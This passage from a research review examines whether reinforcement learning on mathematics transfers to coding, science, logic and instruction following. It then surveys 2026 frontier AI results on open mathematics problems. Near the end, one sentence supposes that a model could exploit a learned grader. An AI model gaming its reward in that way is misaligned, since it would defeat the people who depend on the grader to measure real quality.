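The results in *OMEGA* (2025), which used generated problems from several areas of mathematics, are less encouraging. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem needed two together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The failure to combine skills fits the string experiment, where training on single functions did not teach models to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026)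 likewise reports that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though neither finding explains the failure on new strategies.

Experiments that chain real mathematics problems answer part of the objection. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on linked pairs of existing problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training without pairs, and one with 30 billion scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. Scores on standard tests also improved. Motwani and colleagues found a smaller gain from chaining problems from MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on chains of four rose from 26.0% to 31.4%, compared with 29.0% after ordinary training. These results show that models can learn to carry answers from one real mathematics problem to the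 next, but the steps to follow are still laid out in each chain.

Partial credit is also harder to provide in mathematics than in programming, where test cases supply it easily. Sun and colleagues suggest using marking schemes or proof checkers instead. Kim and Yun's step rewards in Lean added only about one point, but they were given for valid steps rather than for progress toward a complete proof.

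## Tests of transfer beyond mathematics

Training a model to combine string functions helped it play Countdown, but both tasks are artificial. To find out whether training on mathematics helps with ordinary tasks in other subjects, researchers train a model on mathematics alone and test it on those tasks before and after.

Transfer to other mathematics is the easiest kind to find. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the mathematical part of the six-field dataset that Cheng and colleagues used. Accuracy also improved on four other collections, from GSM8K's school word problems to AIME 2024, though contamination may have contributed to the gains on the older ones.

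A model can improve at one kind of mathematics and not at another. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 56.4% to 76.0%, but its score on Countdown, a number puzzle, fell from 1.05% to 0.04%. Before this training, the model struggled with Countdown's rule that each number must appear exactly once, and the training did not fix this.

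Some tests outside mathematics need other kinds of reasoning, such as writing code, answering science questions or solving logic puzzles. Others, such as answering a question about a passage or following instructions on the form of a reply, need little reasoning, and the main concern is whether mathematical training makes a model worse at them.

### A survey of over 20 models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models on three groups of four tests:

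- Mathematics: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.
- Other reasoning: LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (healthcare exams).
- Little reasoning: CoQA (questions about a passage), IFEval (following instructions), HaluEval (recognising made-up content) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

They summarised the results in a Transferability Index:

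relative gain in a group = average over its tests of (trained score − base score) / base score

index = 100 × (relative gain in the other group) / (relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means the relative gain outside mathematics was half the gain in mathematics. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics but got worse elsewhere.

The paper's main table covers 15 models. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. The exception was the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, which scored 59.8% on IFEval, compared with 83.8% for its base model. On other reasoning tasks, 14 of the 15 models had a positive index. By this index, the abstract's statement that most models fail to transfer their gains is true only of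 tasks that need little reasoning.

The two sets of models also had different starting points. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as instruction-tuned models, which already follow requests well, while all six reinforcement learning models began as base models. Qwen2.5-7B scores 80.0% on IFEval in its instruction-tuned version and 47.4% in its base version, so the fine-tuned models had much more instruction-following ability to lose.

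### The controlled comparison

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in different ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. They made one version from solutions written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, and another from solutions written without it. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a final-answer reward. The average scores were:

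| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning on "non-thinking" solutions | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(For other reasoning, the paper prints averages of 45.2 for the "non-thinking" version and 60.0 for reinforcement learning, but the individual scores average 44.1 and 51.0.)

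Reinforcement learning did best in every group, and only fine-tuning made performance worse. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, was 50 times higher for fine-tuning, so the results compare two whole training setups and don't isolate the effect of having a reward.

The index summarizes these results poorly because it divides by the relative gain in mathematics, which was 157% for the "thinking" version and only 18% for the "non-thinking" version. On tasks that need little reasoning, the "thinking" version lost 24.6 points and got an index of −41, while the "non-thinking" version lost only 16.7 points but got −250. The small divisor also gave the "non-thinking" version an index of +741 for other reasoning, the highest in the study, although it got worse at both programming and healthcare questions.

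Low starting scores also inflate the gains. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench's four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%, so it was probably failing to state its answers in a form the scoring program could read. All three kinds of training raised this score to between 65% and 69%. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning's gain in other reasoning falls from 21 points to 9.5. That is still a real improvement, with programming up from 29.7% to 40.6% and GPQA from 42.6% to 57.7%.

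CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, supplied 60% of the gain in points on tasks that need little reasoning. Leaving it out lowers the index from 29 to about 5. CoQA scores seem to depend on how a model phrases its answers, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable model, scored only 9.4%. The results on these tasks are better evidence that reinforcement learning did no harm than that it taught the model anything.

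The losses from fine-tuning may also partly reflect the form of the answers. Huan and colleagues also tested the developer's instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without thinking. It averaged 70.1 on the same four tests without thinking and 29.3 with it. The parameters were identical in both modes, so forgetting cannot explain the difference.

One printed example shows how this can happen. The models had to repeat the request word for word, then write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The "thinking" version went back and forth over the instructions at length, including 3,120 tokens of repetition. The model trained by reinforcement learning repeated the request and wrote the email, but left out the brackets around the title.

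### Drift and forgetting

Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved the model from its starting point, in three ways. First, they recorded the model's activations at every layer on the same questions before and after training, and reduced them to the two directions in which they varied most. They then averaged over the layers and measured the distance between the averages from before and after training. Second, they measured the KL divergence between the token probabilities of the base and trained models. Third, they took text generated by the trained model and checked each token's rank in the base model's predictions.

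All three measures showed less drift after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. On IFEval, the KL divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning on "non-thinking" solutions. The average shift in rank was 0.98 places, compared with 10.6. On a short algebra puzzle, reinforcement learning changed the rank of 15 tokens in the model's answer, while fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions changed 390. The fine-tuned model's answer was also much longer, so it had more tokens whose rank could change.

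Activation drift does not explain the losses well. On tasks that need little reasoning, drift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after fine-tuning on "thinking" solutions (38.2), but the average scores were 53.2 and 21.1 respectively.

KL divergence has more support as an explanation for forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's divergence from its base on the new task predicts how much it forgets, whether it is trained by reinforcement learning or imitation. Reinforcement learning causes less divergence for the same gain. The study tested two possible reasons and found that training on the model's own outputs mattered, but learning from wrong answers as well as right ones did not. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why imitation can do harm even if every demonstration is correct. In its simplified one-token model, the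 student also learns the teacher's style, which disturbs predictions that were already right.

However, the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on transfer vary. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generalises well if the prompts vary and the demonstrations include a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.3% on GPQA after GRPO training on science questions, but only 25.4% after further GRPO training on mathematics. When the mathematics training came first, the model scored 40.8%.

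### Studies that found less transfer

Keeping old skills is different from gaining new ones. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics did less damage than fine-tuning, but that gains outside mathematics were limited. Three of the studies above likewise found weaker or more uneven transfer than Huan and colleagues did. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone:

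| Study and model | Code | Science | Logic and puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base | LiveCodeBench 29.7 → 40.6 | GPQA 42.6 → 57.7 | – |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | HumanEval nearly flat | SuperGPQA nearly flat | Zebra puzzles worse in some larger models |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval 70.1 → 82.0; MBPP 64.8 → 39.2 | – | Zebra puzzles 0.3 → 21.5; knights and knaves 17.9 → 26.7 |
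| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | – | GPQA 10.7 → 19.6 | Knights and knaves 21.3 → 30.3; mixed puzzles 2.1 → 5.9 |

In zebra puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out which person has which job, house or nationality. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the solver works out who always tells the truth and who always lies.

Tan and colleagues tested the largest models of the four studies. Their models got worse at zebra puzzles as training went on, and the researchers suggest that intensive training on mathematics may interfere with other kinds of reasoning. The decline was clearest at 14 billion parameters, not 72 billion, so it did not simply grow with model size. Tan and colleagues also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the limit Yang and colleagues used, so they may have missed gains on puzzles that need long working. Yang and colleagues' later study used a model with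 only 4 billion parameters, so it does not show what happens in large ones.

The starting model explains some of the disagreement. In the study by Li and colleagues, the base model solved almost no zebra puzzles before training on mathematics and 21.5% afterward. But training on code instead raised its score to 31.2%, and the instruction-tuned version fell slightly after training on mathematics, from 31.5% to 29.7%. Much of the base model's gain therefore probably came from learning to present an answer. Knights and knaves puzzles give better evidence of transfer, because the instruction-tuned model also improved on them, from 10.1% to 25.0%.

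The GPQA result from Yang and colleagues has the same weakness. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model scored below that both before and after training on mathematics. In the study by Huan and colleagues, the base model started well above chance, so its gain is more convincing.

The choice of prompt can affect a model's score more than training does. Li and colleagues tested one model, trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles, with three prompt templates. Its score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, was 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4%, depending on the template. A fall from 64.8% to 39.2% on the same test could therefore reflect a poor match between prompt and model as well as a lost skill.

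Results also depend on the choice of test. Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics harms coding, because the model's average score on two coding tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%, but its score on one of them, HumanEval, rose by 12 points. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that two smaller Qwen models scored about the same or slightly better on HumanEval after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

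Research groups can even disagree on whether a model's score rose or fell. Huan and colleagues report that the GPQA score of SimpleRL, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 37.5% to 29.3%. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise from 39.4% to 51.0% for what appears to be the same model.

### Does mathematics help other subjects, or the reverse?

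Yang and colleagues also trained separate copies of their model on science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems in each subject. Every copy improved on MATH-500, by 18 to 26 points. Training on knights and knaves added 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 from training on mathematics. Training on mathematics produced much smaller gains on the other subjects' tests, adding 9.0 points on logic and 3.8 on the puzzles.

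Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen so much mathematics in pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning could draw out what it had learned. They suggest that logic and puzzles were rarer in pretraining, so the model had to practice them specifically. If so, the training sharpened mathematical ability the model already had. More simply, any of the four kinds of training may have taught the model to finish its answers and put them where the scoring program could find them. Both explanations fit the experiments in which random or format-only rewards raised MATH-500 scores.

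Results in Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, show a similar asymmetry. Reasoning Gym is the problem collection that Yu and colleagues also used. Its problems are newly generated, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time and tested it on others:

| Test category | Before | After algebra | After algorithms | After games |
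|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% | 45.2% | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% | – | – |
| Games | 8.4% | 9.2% | – | – |
| ARC (visual patterns as text) | 6.5% | 4.2% | – | 4.3% |

Training on algebra helped most with arithmetic, a little with algorithms and hardly at all with games, while training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points. The reward included a bonus for correct formatting, which may explain some of these results. The same model already solved 48.5% of the problems in MATH, so a geometry score of 0.8% probably isn't due only to ignorance of geometry.

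Training on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks together also raised this model's MATH score by 9.7 points, but raised Llama-3.2-3B's by only 1.1. So transfer from one source of mathematics problems to another also depends on the model.

Other comparisons found more transfer from mathematics than to it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) computes accuracy levels that trained models are guaranteed to exceed. Training on mathematics raised the guaranteed accuracy in every other subject, by up to 25.9 points, while training on other subjects left it unchanged or lower in mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the correct solution from several candidates. Training on mathematics also made the models better at picking correct programs, but training on programs helped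 little with mathematics. One suggested reason is that the tests used to check programs are incomplete and sometimes wrong, which makes the reward noisier.

The conflict with Yang and colleagues' results may come from differences between the starting models. Learning to finish and format answers can look like transfer to mathematics, but a model that already does both has to learn something mathematical to improve.

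### Imitating long solutions

Zhou and colleagues found that imitation can transfer as well, if the solutions are long. They tested two models made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on very small datasets. LIMO had learned from 817 mathematical solutions and s1.1 from 1,000, most of them mathematical. These solutions include checks and changes of approach. To test the effect of length, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the s1.1 solutions to about 420 tokens each and trained a third model on the result. Accuracy, with average response length in tokens, was:

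| Test | Starting model | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 65.4% (414) | 73.1% (2,303) | 73.9% (3,854) | 59.6% (208) |
| GPQA (science) | 50.0% (443) | 55.1% (3,990) | 60.6% (4,318) | 53.5% (312) |
| Zebra puzzles | 26.4% (683) | 44.5% (2,710) | 37.0% (2,971) | 21.1% (529) |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 69.3% (167) | 77.5% (2,390) | 65.9% (2,359) | 52.1% (307) |
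| HumanEval (writing code) | 87.2% (173) | 88.4% (228) | 87.8% (295) | 85.4% (226) |

LIMO improved on every test of general reasoning. It can hardly have learned much science or logic from such a small dataset, so it probably learned a way of working that helps in many subjects. On tasks that need little reasoning, it dropped only slightly, averaging 57.0 in the survey by Huan and colleagues, compared with 60.3 for its starting model. Qwen3-14B-Base declined far more after fine-tuning on 47,000 problems.

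The shortened solutions lowered seven of the eight scores that Zhou and colleagues report, including two for mathematics. The questions were the same, so the form of the solutions must have made the difference. But shortening them also removed the checks and second attempts and replaced the original wording with GPT-4o's, so length was not the only thing that changed.

Longer answers do not always help. On CRUX, s1.1 wrote 14 times as much as its starting model and did worse. Some models also improved without writing more. In the same study, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-32B from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA, with responses of about 530 tokens before and after. Its HumanEval score rose from 79.8% to 91.4% while its responses shrank from 494 tokens to 201. Longer reasoning cannot explain these gains, although learning to stop once the answer is complete might explain the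 gain on HumanEval.

### Telling a skill from a habit

A model trained on mathematics can improve on other tasks because it has transferred a skill, because it has learned to write longer answers in general, or because it formats its answers better. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes, but suitable controls could.

To test whether gains in science or logic come from training on mathematics, researchers can compare the model with one trained to write equally long answers on material without mathematics. If both improve equally, the gains did not depend on mathematics. Researchers can also give the starting and trained models the same number of tokens and prompt the starting model to continue and check its work. If the trained model's lead disappears, it came from length. To rule out formatting as the cause, they can give the starting model worked examples of the required format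 and report separately how often each model produces a readable answer.

The habits that carry over from mathematical training may be quite specific. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models practised proving theorems with the help of a textbook. Models trained with the study's self-learning method also improved on a test of finding information in other subjects, while those trained with a fixed retrieval procedure scored lower on that test than the starting model.

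The most direct evidence of a skill is the method a model uses. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to take a string function's code and an output, and find two different inputs that produce that output. The model can work backwards through the code or try whole strings until one fits. Another language model classified the method used in each solution.

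The trained model worked backwards in 85% of its solutions and was about 90% accurate on problems of the usual difficulty that used functions it had not seen in training. On three harder sets of problems, it worked backwards less than half of the time. Its accuracy was 6% on the hardest set, where inputs and outputs differ in length. In most failures, the model tried one string after another until it reached the token limit, instead of working backwards as it had on easier problems.

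When functions with only one possible input for each output were added to the training problems in equal proportion, the model worked backwards on almost twice the share of harder problems, and its accuracy on them rose considerably. The added problems were less like the harder tests, which mostly asked for several inputs, but they made working backwards more reliable. Accuracy at the usual difficulty was similar with and without them, so a test at that level could not have shown which model had learned a method that would carry over to harder problems.

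## Evidence from the strongest systems

Most of the controlled experiments used small open models and problems that people had already solved. The leading laboratories have since used far stronger models to settle famous open problems, but they publish the proofs and say little about the training. So outside researchers cannot change only the reward and check whether the result holds. They can only compare what the finished system did with what its developer disclosed.

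### Olympiad gold with proofs in prose

At the 2025 IMO, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold-medal threshold. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, both wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the contestants' time limit. The competition's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

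Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, announced the company's result on X and attributed it to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time, rather than a task-specific method. Wei added that long proofs are hard to verify, and that progress on them had meant going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. This suggests that at least part of the reward came from something other than answer matching or Lean, but Wei did not say what.

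According to its announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), Google DeepMind trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. The model explored several lines of thought in parallel.

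Neither announcement described the reward in detail or gave the model's score before reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers published their method, also solved five of the six problems a few months later. It is therefore plausible that the other two systems were also rewarded according to grades on their proofs, but this is a guess.

Olympiad problems are also a limited test of novelty. They are new each year, but the organisers choose ones that a well-prepared student can solve in a few hours with known techniques.

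### Two counterexamples

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

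Erdős's construction was a square grid, which corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi. The model used more complicated number systems with more symmetries, and used tools from algebraic number theory to show that they exist. Specialists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for distances in a plane, so the connection was new. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper.

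OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. Its training may still have included a great deal of mathematics, and the announcement doesn't mention reinforcement learning. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation at answer time. These measurements are useful evidence about search, but they don't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning.

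In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volumes near each point, is a nonzero constant. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking this takes only a short calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

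Finding the counterexample is much harder. Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant could have degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. (The map consists of three such polynomials, so it has 360 coefficients in total, still far too few to expect a solution.) Tao concludes that the example looks "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

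This is a good argument that the model didn't try coefficients blindly, but it doesn't rule out a search guided by mathematical structure. Tao gives a geometric explanation of that structure, in which the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, which is why three points can share one value. We can't tell from the counterexample how the model came to look in the right place, or whether it learned this from text or from rewards. The announcement also credits a person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

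### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex spirals inward and stretches until its speed grows without bound, while its energy stays finite. The proof is difficult because several terms in the equations become enormous and must cancel precisely enough for the force to remain smooth.

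OpenAI used an unreleased model that it had been training since August 28. About 10,000 copies of the model worked at once as agents, exchanging messages, running code and reading a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The work on this problem used about 130 billion tokens, roughly the number in 20 million AIME solutions from Zhang and colleagues' small trained model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that it cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

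OpenAI's staff directed the agents throughout. They assigned some groups to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When the agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the staff could not have contributed much of the mathematics.

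Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the general strategy, which combines infinitely many smooth solutions, layer upon layer, into one that breaks down. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but the combined force in their version was no longer smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, AI systems closed this gap.

A dispute followed over whether the model had also learned from unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used several companies' models to prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They had a Lean-checked proof by August 22 and published it about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says it began its own effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It says it later traced the rumours to this work. TNW's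 *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that, according to Buckmaster, the pair had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. But Buckmaster also says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, and says that no specific user data was accessed to solve the problem. Its researcher Noam Brown adds that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access. The company considers an influence through training unlikely but writes that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" improved its models. OpenAI's policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, allows it to train on what individuals enter into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. TNW notes that whether OpenAI could have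 trained on the pair's data therefore depends on which products and plans they used.

The pair had their Euler proof before August 28, so their work could have influenced the model through training, but the dates are not evidence that it did. The mathematics is also ambiguous as evidence. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used completely different means from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Both groups could have taken that method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. The pair had not yet solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, so even a model trained on every draft would have had to find the rest. Training on the drafts could still affect how much of the approach was the model's own. The most direct test would be to search the training data for them.

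Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, has raised a similar question about an earlier OpenAI result, the first known non-sofic group. He asked whether private ChatGPT sessions on the subject had entered the training data. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI had not publicly addressed the posts.

### Hundreds of results and the Riemann hypothesis

On October 6, OpenAI released results on a wide range of open problems, also from an internal model. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counts 722 papers. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about the limits of approximate computation. The conjecture says that, for a certain kind of puzzle made of many constraints, it is as hard as the hardest problems in NP to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once from puzzles where almost none can.

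*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists a Lean formalisation for this result. About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. OpenAI warns in its repository that some of the others could have issues.

The most informative disclosure in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* is the amount of computation used. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's more computation-heavy service, so a typical result did not need an enormous search like the one for Navier–Stokes. The company also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, along with figures on how many problems the model had attempted, which are needed to calculate a success rate. The announcement does not describe the model's training.

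On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, several times the size of Mathlib. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several proof checkers. People still had to confirm that the Lean theorem states the Riemann hypothesis, and two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof as a proof of the classical conjecture.

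The proof is certainly valid, but its ideas are hard to judge for originality because no readable version exists. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages.

According to Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge, an expert, chose the direction of the work, whereas OpenAI's staff mostly decided where to put their agents.

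### Dividing the credit

These systems solved several open problems, which had no published solutions to copy, and proof checkers or outside mathematicians confirmed the results. The claim that the systems only repeat known solutions is therefore false. Unpublished drafts cannot explain the results either, because someone would have had to write complete solutions to hundreds of problems and keep them private. The results are consistent with a weaker claim, that the systems combine known techniques in new ways. This describes the unit distance construction well, but it also describes much of what mathematicians do.

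Showing that reinforcement learning produced new reasoning takes more evidence. The model must have been trained with it, which is very likely for OpenAI's systems given Wei's statement in 2025, although the 2026 announcements don't mention it. The same model without that training must also fail when given the same agents, instructions and number of tokens, and it must fail because its mathematics is worse. Yang's study of 20 smaller models showed how often a starting model falls behind only because it runs out of tokens, and a model without reinforcement learning might also fail at using tools or cooperating with other agents. None of OpenAI's three announcements reports such a comparison.

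Even that comparison would not divide the credit neatly, because training and search multiply each other's effect. Suppose a base model finds a certain proof once in a trillion attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to once in a million. A checker recognises the proof when it appears. The chances of finding it are:

| Model | One attempt | Ten million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0000000001% | 0.001% |
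| After reinforcement learning | 0.0001% | 99.995% |

Removing either the training or the search makes success very unlikely, so someone who removed only one of them would give it nearly all the credit. The same is true of pretraining, which gave the base model its one-in-a-trillion chance, and of human direction if it reduces the number of approaches the agents must try.

This would count as expansion, even though the base model could already write the proof. The frontier results could all be of this kind, or the trained models could be taking steps their base models would practically never take, and the proofs look the same in both cases.

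### Weaker results outside mathematics

The same generation of models has so far had much less impressive results in research where no program can check the answer. If reinforcement learning on mathematics had produced a general ability to reason, these models should do well there too.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. When graded by hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better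 work by people.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement more directly by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Wang repeated the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026) and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs and one answer to each, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the exact ranking of models is unreliable, but the gap between models and people is harder to attribute to chance.

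One explanation is that rewards are easier to define in mathematics, whereas the value of a research proposal may not be clear for years. Training that kind of judgement would require expert labels, which are scarce, or a learned grader, which a model can exploit. If so, reinforcement learning works well where the reward is good, and its effects transfer only partly, as in the controlled transfer studies.

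But the same pattern could appear even if training had improved reasoning equally everywhere. A proof checker can find one correct proof among thousands of attempts, but no comparable tool can pick the best of 10,000 research proposals. The mathematical results therefore resemble pass@k for a very large k, while Epoch's grades are closer to ordinary accuracy. The laboratories also chose which mathematical results to announce, whereas Epoch averaged over all its tasks.

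Pretraining is another possible explanation. Many finished proofs are published, but researchers seldom write down why they abandoned a project or preferred one proposal to another, so a base model has less text from which to learn those judgments. The models also differ, since OpenAI's mathematical results in September and October came from internal models and Epoch tested public ones. A laboratory could narrow the possible explanations by testing one model on TASTE and a set of unsolved mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computation each time.
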